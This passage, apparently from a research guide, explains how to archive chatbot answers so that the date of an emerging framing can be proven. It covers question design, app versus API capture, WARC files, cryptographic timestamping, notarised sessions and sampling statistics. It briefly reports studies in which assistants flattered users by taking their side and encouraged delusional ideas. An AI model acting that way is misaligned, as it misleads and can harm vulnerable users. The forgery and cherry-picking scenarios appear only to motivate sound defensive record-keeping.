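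Dividing prompts into generic and adversarial is also too coarse for studying framings. ISD classed "Will there be ICE officers at the polls in Arizona?" as generic, although it brings immigration enforcement into a question about voting. The researchers published every prompt in both languages, so anyone can check for such premises or repeat the test with the same wording.

The researchers point out that their test provides little evidence about new disputes. They took the adversarial prompts from claims that journalists and fact-checkers had already covered, and the assistants relied heavily on that coverage. In the first week of a controversy, there may be no fact-checks. The assistants did worse on less concrete claims, and five of the six failed to refute a question about the illegal collection of ballots in North Carolina.

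### Paraphrases, languages and follow-up questions

A framing may appear in a chatbot's answer only because of how the question was worded, so each issue needs several versions of the question. *IssueBench* provides ready-made templates based on real requests. To create them, Röttger and colleagues had annotators go through 8,700 requests for help with writing, replace the issue with a blank, and delete anything that signalled approval or disapproval. The annotators kept the users' spelling mistakes, such as "poeem" in one template.

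Because the templates are separate from the issues, the method is useful for emerging controversies. On the day the insurer story appears, an archivist can insert "a company's chatbot built from a dead employee's messages" into templates that have been in use for months. The archivist still needs to choose the inserted words carefully, because they can change the answers. When Röttger and colleagues added "being good" to the issue, GPT-4o-mini wrote consistently positive texts on 167 of the 212 issues. When they added "being bad", it wrote consistently negative texts on 197.

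In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) adapted the method for Sweden's 2026 election. They translated 77 templates into Swedish and combined them with 107 policy proposals, most of them from online questionnaires that match voters with parties. Their supposedly neutral prompts asked for texts such as an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro". None of the six models wrote mainly opposing texts on any proposal. Bruinsma and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may be partly responsible. It very likely is, since an essay on why a country should do something will usually argue for it.

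All these templates are requests for a piece of writing. Someone who has just read about the insurer may be more likely to ask whether the firm is allowed to do this. Röttger and colleagues note that the same procedure could produce templates for people seeking information, and an archive would need both kinds.

A question's breadth matters as much as its phrasing. In the ISD test, assistants answered questions about Utah's rule that postal voters write a four-digit identification number on their ballots. If the number is missing, officials can check the signature instead. When asked about this directly, assistants mentioned the signature check in 10 of 12 answers. They mentioned it in only 4 of 36 answers to three broader questions about postal voting. An archive built only from broad questions will miss some framings that an assistant would readily give in response to a narrower one.

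Archivists also have to choose languages. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) used the main local language for each dispute, or both languages when it involved two countries, such as Turkish and Greek for the Aegean islands. An English-only archive would be unlikely to contain "cyber tomb raiding". But an answer in a local language may still draw on foreign sources. Suzgun and colleagues found that models answering questions in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

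Translation can change the framing too. In English, ISD asked why Colorado is "against cleaning its voter rolls", but in Spanish it asked why the state refuses to purge them (*se niega a purgar*). In American debates, supporters of removing names tend to call it cleaning, while opponents tend to call it purging. The Spanish verb may not have the same political connotation, but only a fluent speaker who knows the dispute can judge that. While a controversy's vocabulary is still forming, a plain description of the facts is safer to translate than a slogan.

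People also ask follow-up questions, which ISD's single-question test did not cover. An archivist can include them, using wording fixed in advance to avoid introducing a framing, such as "What else might people disagree about here?" If the labour framing appears only in reply to that question, the archivist should note this, because many users would have stopped reading after the first answer. A follow-up improvised in response to the assistant is less useful because it may contain the archivist's own idea, and nobody can repeat it in the same form next week.

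### Late starts and standing questions

An archive cannot show how an assistant framed an issue before the first query, whereas researchers can search newspapers from long before the archive began. Starting late therefore makes assistants seem to have adopted a framing later than they did. Suppose the assistant in the insurer case would have described the chatbot as unpaid labour from the day the story broke. If the first query was on March 5, the assistant would appear to have used this framing three weeks before the newspaper column of March 26, but if it was on April 2, the assistant would appear to have used it a week after the column.

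If an archive starts late and its answer still predates any human use of the framing that researchers can find, the delay has only shortened the assistant's recorded lead. If the answer comes after human use, researchers can't tell whether the assistant was late or the archivist was. The delay also gives the assistant more time to find human commentary through web search.

A framing already present in the first round, on March 5, may have been available for months, so that date is only the latest possible start. If the framing is missing from many answers on March 5 and 6 and common from March 7, the archivist has probably recorded a change and can date it to within a day. A weekly schedule would have left a gap of up to seven days.

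Broad standing questions can partly make up for late starts. They ask about possible disputes without naming a case, as in "What new moral disputes does this technology raise?" Suppose an archivist had been asking this about workplace chatbots since the previous autumn, and an answer from November warned that firms could go on profiting from dead employees' work without paying for it. The first-detection date would move back to November, before the claims handler had died. The assistant could not have taken the idea from coverage of her case, although it could still have taken it from the older essays on dead labour.

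The weakness of standing questions is that their answers vary so much. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers asked ChatGPT on two different days for news events from March 2025, and the two sets of events for the same type of user were mostly different. A question about possible future disputes has even more acceptable answers, so one reply that does not mention unpaid labour is very weak evidence that the assistant never offered the idea.

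Somewhat narrower questions should help. An archivist could combine 20 technologies with ten areas of life, such as work, family and medicine, and ask what people might disagree about in each of the 200 combinations. For example, "What disputes could arise when companies build chatbots from their employees' messages?" specifies the practice but leaves open whether the problem is pay, privacy or impersonation. A reply that warns of "ethical concerns about employee data" would be too vague to count as an early appearance of the labour framing, because it doesn't state that the firm is getting work out of someone it no longer pays.

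## Capturing an answer and proving its date

Once a question is on the list, someone has to ask the assistant and save the reply in a form that a sceptic can check later. In the insurer case, this happens on the morning of March 5. A script opens a new browser profile, logs in to the assistant's website, switches memory off and starts a fresh chat. It records the model name shown in the menu, pastes in the prompt and sends it. When the answer is complete, the script saves the text, a screenshot and the traffic between browser and server. It then saves every page the answer cites. It also sends the same prompt to the assistant's API and stores that reply separately. Finally, it computes a short fingerprint of the saved files and sends it to a timestamping service.

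### The app and the programming interface

An application programming interface (API) lets a program send text to a model and receive the reply. Most researchers collect answers this way because it is fast and easy to automate. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), which deals with health questions, notes that some researchers instead copy replies out of the chat window by hand. These copies match what a patient would see, but copying by hand is hard to do at scale when models change often.

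*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) sets out, layer by layer, how the API and the chatbot interface expose different things.

| | Consumer app | API |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's standing instructions | Present but hidden | None, unless the researcher adds some |
| Model | A product name in a menu | An identifier, sometimes with a date in it |
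| Randomness and reasoning settings | Mostly chosen by the company | Often adjustable |
| Information about the user | Memory, past chats and custom instructions | Only what the researcher sends |
| Web search and other tools | May start automatically | Off unless requested |
| Reply | Formatted text with citations, possibly filtered | Raw data |

Neither route reveals exactly which version of the trained model produced a reply.

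To measure the difference, Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts through the apps and the API to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families, five times each, between March and May 2026. Their software waited until every session was ready, then submitted the prompts within seconds of each other, so an update was unlikely to fall between them. Across nine standard tests, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. The apps were also slightly less consistent when a prompt was repeated.

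The gap was much larger on a test about blame, the part of the study closest to framing. The test pairs posts by people asking whether they behaved badly with versions that reverse the moral positions. A model that sides with the writer both times is flattering the writer. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this for about 27 percent of pairs through the API and 56 percent in the app. An archivist who used only the API would have had a poor idea of how the app's answers assigned blame.

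An archivist may not be able to make the API behave like the app by adjusting its settings. Wang and colleagues tried giving the API versions of the app's hidden instructions that had circulated publicly. This brought the API's consistency close to the app's, but the average accuracy gap, counting differences in either direction, fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the randomness settings had no significant effect. The researchers could not confirm that the app and the API used the same model, so some of the gap may come from a difference between models. They had also switched off search and memory wherever they could, and people who leave these on may get answers that differ even more from the API's.

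Most of those tests have short, checkable answers. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) instead compared the API and the app in 56 open-ended conversations of 20 turns each, with another model playing a user who had conspiratorial or delusional ideas. The API models it used are meant for evaluating how ChatGPT behaves, according to OpenAI's documentation. With GPT-4o, behaviour such as flattery and encouraging delusions was nearly twice as intense through the API as in the app, and the app referred users to outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. The comparison is imperfect because the simulated user reacted to each reply, so the conversations diverged. Still, if the gap can change direction between models, no fixed correction will turn API answers into app answers.

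ChatGPT's app has no exact API equivalent, so in AI Watchman, Dai and colleagues emulate it by counting a page as refused if either the GPT model or OpenAI's separate moderation filter rejects it. This reasonably estimates whether a user would get an answer, but not what the answer would contain.

The app capture should therefore be the main evidence of what people could read. The API capture is still worth making at the same moment, because its settings are known and anyone with a key can repeat it.

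App captures are harder to keep going. Companies' terms of service may forbid automated browsing, even for research. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours, and waited two hours whenever a site told them to slow down. At that rate, one day's list of 200 prompts takes more than one three-hour window. In Byrne (2026), *IIPC Web Archiving Conference 2026 report from the UK Web Archive*, Nicola Bingham of the British Library says bot detection, CAPTCHAs and platform lock-downs have made large-scale web archiving far more difficult than it was a few years ago. For the few questions that matter most, an archive can fall back on people copying answers by hand, as Kirgis's research assistants did.

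### What the record needs

A saved answer is of little use if nobody can tell what produced it. The entries below are for the invented March 5 capture.

| Field | Example entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Exact prompt | The facts of the case, then "What, if anything, is at stake here?" | The wording can supply the framing |
| Earlier turns | None | An earlier message can supply it too |
| Full answer | Plain text, formatted page, screenshot and raw data | A framing may appear late in the answer, and headings show what the answer stresses |
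| Time | Sent 09:14:07 UTC, finished 09:14:31 UTC | The order of events may depend on hours, and local dates differ |
| Model names | The name displayed in the menu, and the identifier returned by the API | Either name may stay the same when the model changes |
| Settings | Standard reasoning level, no custom instructions | A stored instruction can steer every answer |
| Account type | Paid, created for the archive | Companies may serve subscribers and free users differently |
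| Memory | Off, no past chats | The assistant may adapt to what it has stored |
| Location | Country and network address | Search results and company rules can vary by place |
| Language | English for both prompt and menus | The assistant may draw on different sources in another language |
| Search status | Available, and used for this answer | Search lets new human writing into the answer |
| Cited pages | Three addresses, with a saved copy of each | Pages change or disappear |

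Archivists can't always control these conditions. Wang and colleagues could not turn off web search in Gemini, so they added an instruction not to use it to each prompt. A record of such a capture should include that instruction in the prompt and list search as available. Archivists should enter "unknown" for anything they don't know, such as whether the company had put the account in an experimental group, because a blank would be ambiguous.

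Batch dates like AI Watchman's are good enough for a graph of refusals over several months, but in the insurer case, a date that is several days late could make an answer appear to follow a newspaper column that it preceded. The record should include both when the prompt was sent and when the answer was completed.

For API captures, the record also needs the address that received the request, because some resellers of well-known models may not deliver the model they advertise. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, cites an audit that identified 17 such unofficial services, which appeared in 187 research papers. Nearly 46 percent of the endpoints tested failed a check of the model's identity.

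Tracing a framing to a cited page depends on saved copies of that page, which are easy to neglect. Suppose the assistant cites the local reporter's story of March 2, and on March 9 the newspaper adds a quotation in which the dead woman's sister complains that the firm is still getting work out of her. Anyone who opens the page in April will assume that the assistant took the labour framing from the sister. A copy from March 5 shows that the quotation was not there yet. This copy isn't conclusive, because the assistant's search tool may have used an older stored version of the page, but it is far better evidence than the April one.

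### WARC files and fabricated captures

Web archives usually store captures in WARC (Web ARChive) files. A WARC file contains the messages that passed between the capturing software and a web server. One entry might hold the request for a page and another the server's reply. Labels on the entries give the address, the length of the content, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the data. Replay software uses the file to display the page as the capturing software received it.

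Recording the web traffic behind a chat page lets a researcher search the text, follow the links and examine data that the page never displayed, none of which a screenshot allows. Chat windows load their content through scripts after the user has logged in, so the capture has to run through a real browser. The traffic also includes the login credentials of the archive's account. The archivist has to remove them before publication and should keep the untouched original in restricted storage, with a cryptographic hash of each version.

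A WARC file does not prove that the exchange took place. In 2023, the Harvard Library Innovation Lab, which develops the Perma.cc service for preserving web pages cited in court opinions, asked ChatGPT to forge one containing an "About" page from an imaginary 1998 version of the lab's website. The page looked convincing, but the file lacked the page's address, gave wrong lengths, repeated identifiers that should have been unique and had placeholders where the fingerprints belonged. When the lab asked ChatGPT to add the missing address and change the page's title, it did both on the first try.

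Those faults don't protect against forgery, since an ordinary program can calculate the correct lengths and fingerprints. The lab notes that the format was designed to be easy to write, that few of its fields are mandatory, and that a person could write a valid file from scratch. It recommends that archivists "seal and stamp" their files, for example with cryptographic signatures.

A chatbot answer is easier to forge than a 1998 website because it is mostly text, and the forger doesn't have to imitate the assistant's style. In April, after the column about unpaid posthumous labour has appeared, anyone can ask the assistant to discuss the case in those terms, save the reply and change every date in the file to March 5. An expert who studied the prose would find nothing wrong with it, because the assistant did write it and only the date is false.

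### Fixing the date

Timestamping defeats that forgery. It takes three steps, and the archivist never has to show the files to anyone else.

The first step is to *hash* each file. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing even one comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with a given hash, so the hash can be used to identify the file.

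The second step combines the day's hashes so that one timestamp can cover all of them. The standard method is a *Merkle tree*. Suppose the archive saved four files on March 5: the app capture (A), the API capture (B), the reporter's story (C) and the answer to a control question (D). Writing + for joining two strings end to end, the script calculates

- H(AB) = hash of H(A) + H(B)
- H(CD) = hash of H(C) + H(D)
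- root = hash of H(AB) + H(CD)

A change to any of the four files would change the root. To prove later that file A belongs to the tree, the archivist hands over A, H(B) and H(CD). The verifier hashes A, hashes the result together with H(B), hashes that together with H(CD), and compares the final hash with the root. Files B, C and D stay private. Each doubling of the number of files adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a day with 1,024 files needs ten hashes. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* reports that the developer Peter Todd used Merkle trees to timestamp the Internet Archive's 750 million files.

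In the third step, an outside service attaches a date to the root. Under RFC 3161, an internet standard, the archivist sends the root to a timestamping authority, which adds the current time and signs the two together within seconds. Anyone who checks the date later has to trust that the authority's clock was right, that the authority did not backdate the signature and that nobody had stolen its key. The certificates behind these signatures also expire, so a long-lived archive has to renew its timestamps.

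OpenTimestamps, the system Todd used, places the date in the public record of Bitcoin transactions instead. Its servers collect hashes from many users, combine them in a larger Merkle tree and write the root into a transaction. According to OpenTimestamps' *A timestamping proof standard*, the servers are free and require no registration. Thousands of computers hold copies of the transaction record, and rewriting an old entry would be enormously expensive. Fassbender, in a draft technical standard for using this method with public logs, explains that the operator of an ordinary log can delay entries, backdate them or show different versions to different auditors, whereas a Bitcoin entry can be checked without trusting any operator. Confirmation can take hours, and the recorded time may be off by an hour or two, but that hardly matters when the lead is three weeks. An archive can use both methods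 so that a failure of one would not destroy the evidence.

OpenTimestamps defines a timestamp as proof that data existed before some point in time, and a timestamp proves nothing more. Three versions of the insurer case show the limits of that proof.

| How the file came about | Does its March 5 timestamp check out? |
|---|---|
| The assistant wrote the answer on March 5 | Yes |
| The archivist typed the answer on March 5 and labelled it as the assistant's | Yes |
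| The assistant wrote the answer on April 2, and the archivist changed the dates in the file | No, because its hash does not lead to the March 5 root |

The timestamp rules out the April forgery, but not one made on March 5. If the archivist invented the answer that day, every hash would match and the date would be correct. The phrase "unpaid posthumous labour" would have existed three weeks before the newspaper column, but the archivist would have written it rather than the chatbot.

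On March 5, a dishonest archivist could invent 50 answers, each with a different framing, and timestamp them all under one root. After the column appears, the archivist could reveal the answer that matches it and delete the other 49. The proof for the surviving file would look the same as it would in an honest archive. Someone could do the same with genuine answers by asking the assistant 50 times and keeping only the reply that best anticipated the column. Publishing the full list of hashes behind each day's root, with the number of files, and later releasing all the files would make any missing file visible.

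### Proving that the assistant wrote it

The most direct evidence would be a signature from the company that runs the assistant. Guan's AEX is a design for adding such signatures to existing APIs. The server would hash the request and the reply, sign the two hashes together and attach the signature to the reply. Anyone could then check it with the company's public key. If the reply arrives in pieces, as when text appears word by word, the server would add each piece to a chain of hashes, so removing, reordering or cutting off part of the answer would break the chain.

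Signed answers would cost archives almost nothing, but the companies would have to build the signing system. Guan has tested a prototype only in a simulated setting. AEX is also designed for APIs, and a signature on an API reply doesn't authenticate what the app displayed. Guan acknowledges that even a valid signature doesn't prove which trained model was used or that there were no hidden instructions. The design also lets the person making the request leave some fields out of the signed hash. An archive should always include the whole request, because otherwise an archivist could leave out an instruction to mention unpaid labour. The evidence also depends on the company's honesty. A company that wanted credit for an early insight could sign an answer that its assistant never gave, although it could not backdate the independent timestamp.

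*Attested web sessions* don't need the company's help. TLS, the protocol that already encrypts web traffic, does not by itself prove where an answer came from. *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026), by the open-source web authentication project TLSNotary, explains why. The browser and the server share the same secret key, which assures each that a message came from the other but also lets the browser's owner fabricate a reply that passes every check. A transcript that the archivist recorded alone is therefore no more convincing than a screenshot.

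TLSNotary adds a witness, called a notary, to the live connection. In the stronger of its two modes, the archivist's computer and the notary each hold part of the key, and neither can complete the connection alone. The notary cannot read the conversation. At the end, it signs a statement that a genuine session took place, with a cryptographic commitment to what the two sides exchanged. The archivist can later publish the answer while hiding the account's password, and anyone can check the published text against the statement. Nobody can add a notary after the session has ended, so this method cannot authenticate answers that archives have already collected.

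In the other mode, the notary's computer relays the encrypted traffic between the archivist and the server, and the archivist afterwards proves that the text matches it. TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) gives times of 1 to 2 seconds for a short exchange in this mode and 3 to 15 seconds in the stronger one. In the faster mode, however, someone who controls the network between the notary and the server could redirect the connection to a fake server, according to TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026). The requests also come from the notary's network address. Websites often block addresses in data centres, and an assistant that uses the user's location may answer as though the archivist were somewhere else.

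The stronger mode uses a lot of bandwidth. TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* projects about 39 megabytes of uploads for a one-kilobyte request and a 100-kilobyte reply. At that size, 200 prompts a day would require nearly 8 gigabytes of daily uploads per assistant. Most of the part that varies with message size comes from what the archivist sends, at about 10 megabytes per kilobyte, so long prompts and conversations with many turns use much more bandwidth.

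Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, tried the method on real model APIs, including Anthropic's. With a short prompt, the first notarised call typically took 15 to 80 percent longer than an ordinary one. By the 32nd message of a conversation, calls took about two to seven times as long, because each request repeats the whole conversation so far. The public notary they used accepted at most 4 kilobytes of outgoing and 16 kilobytes of incoming data per session. Single questions would usually fit within those limits, and an archive with longer questions could run its own notary, as the researchers did.

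The experiments did not include consumer apps, whose requests also carry login data and other overhead. The software is still maturing. TLSNotary released its first beta on November 14, 2026, and works with version 1.2 of TLS. The roadmap of PSE, the group behind the project, listed support for version 1.3 as paused in the spring. If a company stopped accepting version 1.2, the archive could no longer notarise that company's answers.

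The bigger weakness is that the notary must be trusted, since it could conspire with the archivist to invent a session. TLSNotary suggests requiring statements from several independent notaries and accepting a result only if enough of them agree. Grigor and colleagues add that a stolen signing key would undermine the proofs and that someone could present an old proof as a new one. Passing off an old answer as new could not make a framing seem to have started earlier than it did, but it could make the framing seem to have lasted longer.

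An attested session proves only that a particular server sent a particular text. The archivist may have planted the framing beforehand, in the account's custom instructions or in an earlier chat that the assistant remembered. The method also lets people hide parts of a session, so an archivist could conceal an earlier message. An archive should therefore reveal everything except credentials and begin each session by capturing the account's settings page. This would rule out the easiest ways of influencing an answer, though not all of them.

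Several libraries or universities can capture an answer independently using existing technology. They agree on the wording of a question and send it at the same hour from their own accounts, and each timestamps its own files before seeing anyone else's. If three institutions in different countries all record an answer about unpaid labour on March 5, a forger would have to corrupt all three to fake the record. The method works with the consumer app and can also reveal that one institution's account was unusual.

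The institutions' texts will differ because the assistant's answers vary. They can confirm that the assistant offered the labour framing to several people that day, but usually not that it used the exact phrase "unpaid posthumous labour". If only one institution records the framing, its answer may be rare or fake, and the institutions can't tell which from the other captures. A notarised session could show whether the answer was real, so the two methods work well together. One library could act as notary for another.

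Staff and accounts are the main expense of independent captures. Wang and colleagues used 11 paid accounts, and each institution would need its own set, along with staff to repair the scripts whenever a website changes. Institutions that share software are also less independent than they look. In Byrne's conference report, the web-archive researcher Andrea Kocsis warns that a handful of people maintain Browsertrix, a widely used capture tool. If three libraries relied on the same tool and it cut off long answers, all three would lose the same final paragraphs. At least one of them should use different software or have someone copy the answers by hand.

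## How many answers to collect each time

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question at about the same time. These differences, called *sampling variance*, limit what a missing framing can prove. If an archive holds only one answer from March 5 and it doesn't mention unpaid labour, the assistant may never have used that framing, or it may have used it in half its answers to the question that morning.

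### Why identical questions get different answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature T, a token's chance is proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1/T.

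Suppose an answer about the insurer has reached "the firm is exploiting her", and the candidates for the next word are "work" (60 percent), "name" (30 percent) and "labour" (10 percent). At temperature 0.5, the chances become 78, 20 and 2 percent. Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before choosing one. If the software kept only the most likely words, stopping once their combined chance reached 85 percent, "labour" could not appear at that point. Each token also influences the ones after it, so an answer that continues with "name" will probably go on to discuss impersonation.

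A model can give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) gave five models eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times each at temperature zero, and accuracy varied by up to 15 percent between runs. On college mathematics, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for half the questions, but it didn't write identical text in all ten runs for any question. Longer answers varied more, which is a problem for an archive of essays. When the researchers ran a small model on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations, the results were identical every time.

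Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the problem to server load. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the last digits. Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects that order. A busy server can therefore calculate slightly different probabilities from a quiet one, which can change the token the model picks when two are almost tied. The researchers asked a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, but then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. When the researchers made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

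Archivists can't make that repair to a company's servers, and they often can't choose the temperature either. Even developers can't set it for GPT-5, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025). Temperature zero would be a poor choice for an archive anyway, because the public receives randomly sampled answers, including the less likely ones.

Web search adds further variation. In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) put 32 Swiss consumer questions to four AI search services up to ten times each. Two answers to the same question within 24 hours shared an average of only 32 to 43 percent of their cited sources. The overlap between consecutive days was about the same, so most of the turnover was not due to the passage of time. ChatGPT cited a source in only 42 percent of its runs. In the insurer case, one answer might draw on the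 local reporter's story and another, a minute later, on no news at all.

Companies may also route identical requests to different versions of a model, or test a change on some users. Outsiders see only the combined effect of these causes.

### How much the answers vary

*Stochastic lies* (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2024) provides the measurement closest to political framing. In October 2023, four people each entered the same 28 questions about Russian disinformation on the war in Ukraine into Perplexity, Google Bard and Bing Chat, always in a new chat. The researchers coded whether each answer matched the facts established by experts. The accuracy of the answers differed between two people using the same chatbot on as few as 3 percent of the questions (Perplexity) and as many as 53 percent (Bing Chat). One person who asked Bard whether Ukraine had committed genocide in the Donbas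 region got the answer that it had not, while another got the answer that this was a realistic possibility.

Those chatbots are long out of date, but newer ones still give varying answers. For *Ask Again* (2026), Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer collected 60,000 answers from the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026. They asked each service 200 questions that call for a list, such as requests for recommendations or warning signs, 50 times in each of two countries. Two answers to the same question named a different first item 32 percent of the time. ChatGPT's answers were more alike, but not identical, when they shared a search query and cited the same websites.

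Archivists who record which framing comes first face the same instability. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues tested how many answers it takes to identify the item that a service most often puts first. When that item led the runner-up by at least 40 percentage points, eight answers were almost always enough. When the lead was 10 points or less, eight answers identified it about half the time and 25 answers about 60 percent of the time. If an assistant opens with the labour framing nearly as often as the impersonation framing, an archive should report both shares and not say which is more common.

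Answers to subjective questions were less stable than answers to objective ones, and questions about a new controversy are mostly subjective. The researchers' own questions got more stable answers than questions from existing collections, which include real users' prompts. Archivists who write all their own questions may therefore underestimate how much a chatbot's answers to the public vary.

Long research reports vary most. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) compared ten reports generated from the same prompt. Any two typically shared about one in eight of the people, organisations and other entities they named, and about 1 percent of their citations. Tightly constrained answers vary much less. In Vasilyev's test of chat interfaces, two scores given to the same presidential action on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average, on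 a scale from −5 to +5.

### The chance of seeing a framing

Suppose an assistant uses the labour framing in a share *p* of its answers, and each answer is an independent draw. The chance that one answer lacks the framing is 1 − p. The chance that all *n* answers lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a chatbot uses a framing in 10 percent of its answers, the chance of seeing that framing at least once in 20 answers is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. For a framing used 1 percent of the time, the chance is only 18 percent. Solving 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.95 for n, where p is the share of answers that use the framing, gives the number of answers needed for a 95 percent chance.

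| Share of answers with the framing | Seen in 15 answers | Seen in 20 | Seen in 25 | Answers needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 11 |
| 10% | 79% | 88% | 93% | 29 |
| 5% | 54% | 64% | 72% | 59 |
| 1% | 14% | 18% | 22% | 299 |

The same formula gives an upper limit on how often the assistant uses a framing that appears in none of the collected answers. If the framing is absent from all 20 answers, the upper limit on its true share at 95 percent confidence solves (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14 percent. An archivist can therefore write that the assistant probably used the framing in fewer than one answer in seven, but 20 answers cannot show that it never used the framing.

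For larger samples, the limit is roughly 3 divided by n, the number of answers. If the framing appears in none of 100 answers, the limit is about 3 percent. An archive that collects 20 answers a week could reach that figure by pooling five weeks, provided the assistant did not change during that time, but the result would show only that the framing was rare over the five weeks as a whole.

These calculations concern a framing that somebody already has in mind. An archivist may also want to know how many framings the sample has missed, and the number that appear exactly once can suggest this. *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (Żatuchin, 2026) applied this approach to companies, asking six models 50 shopping questions 15 times each and listing every organisation in the answers. For each of the five models without web search, 43 to 46 of the 50 questions produced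 at least one organisation that appeared in only one answer, so 15 answers had probably not found every organisation.

If Q₁ is the number of items that appear in exactly one of n answers, then a randomly chosen last answer adds Q₁/n new items on average. If an archive has 20 answers and three framings that each appear once, the next answer should add about 0.15 new framings, or roughly one for every seven answers. The estimate depends on how coders distinguish framings. When Żatuchin had a model redo the list of valid company names, the set of organisations changed for half of the 4,500 answers, and company names are much easier to tell apart than framings.

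### None of 20, then four of 20

Suppose that on March 5 the archivist collects 20 answers about the insurer, and none contains the phrase "unpaid posthumous labour". On March 12, four of 20 contain it. The assistant seems to have picked up the phrase during the week, perhaps from something it found online.

Fisher's exact test checks whether chance alone could explain the difference. Four of the 40 answers contain the phrase. If the date made no difference, any four of the 40 would be equally likely to be the ones with the phrase. There are 91,390 ways to choose four answers from 40, and 4,845 of them take all four from the second week, so the probability of that result is 4,845/91,390, or 5.3 percent. Finding all four in the first week would have been equally striking and is equally likely, so the two-sided probability is 10.6 percent.

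By the usual 5 percent standard, the record does not establish that the phrase was new to the assistant on March 12. An assistant that had always used it in 10 percent of its answers would use it in none of 20 answers about 12 percent of the time, and in four or more about 13 percent of the time. The test also doesn't rule out a change. If the assistant had gone from never using the phrase to using it in one answer out of five, collecting 20 answers a week would have given a significant result only 37 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for 40 answers a week.

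One authentic answer from before March 26 is still enough to show that the assistant used the phrase before that day's newspaper column. It is uncertain when the assistant began using the phrase, and therefore which articles could have been its source. The phrase's true share of answers on March 12 is also uncertain, because four out of 20 is compatible with anything from 6 to 44 percent.

The archivist also needs to choose which phrase to compare before looking at the results. Someone who compares 100 phrases between two weeks can expect up to five to show a significant difference at the 5 percent level even if the assistant has not changed.

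### When the answers are not independent

The formulas above assume that the answers are independent. Twenty answers collected within ten minutes may all depend on the same search results, server or experimental group, and would then contain less information than 20 independent ones. Spreading the questions over the day and over several accounts reduces this risk. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found some evidence against such dependence in logged-out use. Exact copies of an answer were rare, and answers close together in time were no more alike than answers further apart.

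Different wordings cause a larger problem. If the 20 answers come from four wordings, with five answers each, a wording that mentions the woman's wages may bring out the labour framing in all five of its answers while the other 15 lack it. A standard correction from survey research divides the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of answers per wording and *ρ* measures how alike answers to the same wording are. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.3, the 20 answers give about as much information as nine independent ones, and the upper limit after no sightings rises from 14 to about 28 percent.

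An archive still needs several question wordings, so the archivist should report sightings separately for each one and keep the mix the same every week. Otherwise, a rise from none to four sightings may only mean that the second week had more questions about wages. In a report for the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend explicit statistical models for AI evaluations. These models can estimate how much of the variation comes from each source.

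### Fifteen to 25 repetitions

Metaxa and Engler advise repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times "to get a reliable result". They attribute the figure to their own preliminary research and do not say what kind of result it makes reliable.

The advice is sound for common framings. A framing that appears in a quarter of answers will almost certainly show up in a sample of 15 answers, and one that appears in a tenth will probably show up in a sample of 25. But a framing that appears in only 1 percent of answers will be absent from about four out of five samples of 25. Rare framings matter here because an assistant may use a new framing only occasionally before it becomes common. At a service with millions of users, 1 percent of the answers to a popular question could reach thousands of people.

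In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) arrives at a similar range for a different task. In his simulations, five answers per group detected a large difference in the number of brands mentioned only 15 to 19 percent of the time, and it took 15 to 25 answers to reach 80 percent. An earlier version of the paper recommended fixed numbers of answers, but he withdrew those recommendations after finding that they rested on synthetic data. He now advises running a pilot study, then calculating the number of answers from how much answers to the same question vary compared with answers to different questions. All his data concern brands, and his company sells a product that uses the method.

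*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, recommends collecting answers until the margin of error is small enough for the decision being made. Archivists can't go back and collect more answers for a past date, so they have to decide how many are enough before knowing which issues will matter.

### The smallest change a test can detect

An archive that reports "no change" should also include how large a change it could have missed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) explains how to calculate this. The paper is about safety questions, such as whether further training makes a model more inclined to seek resources for itself, but the method applies to any repeated question.

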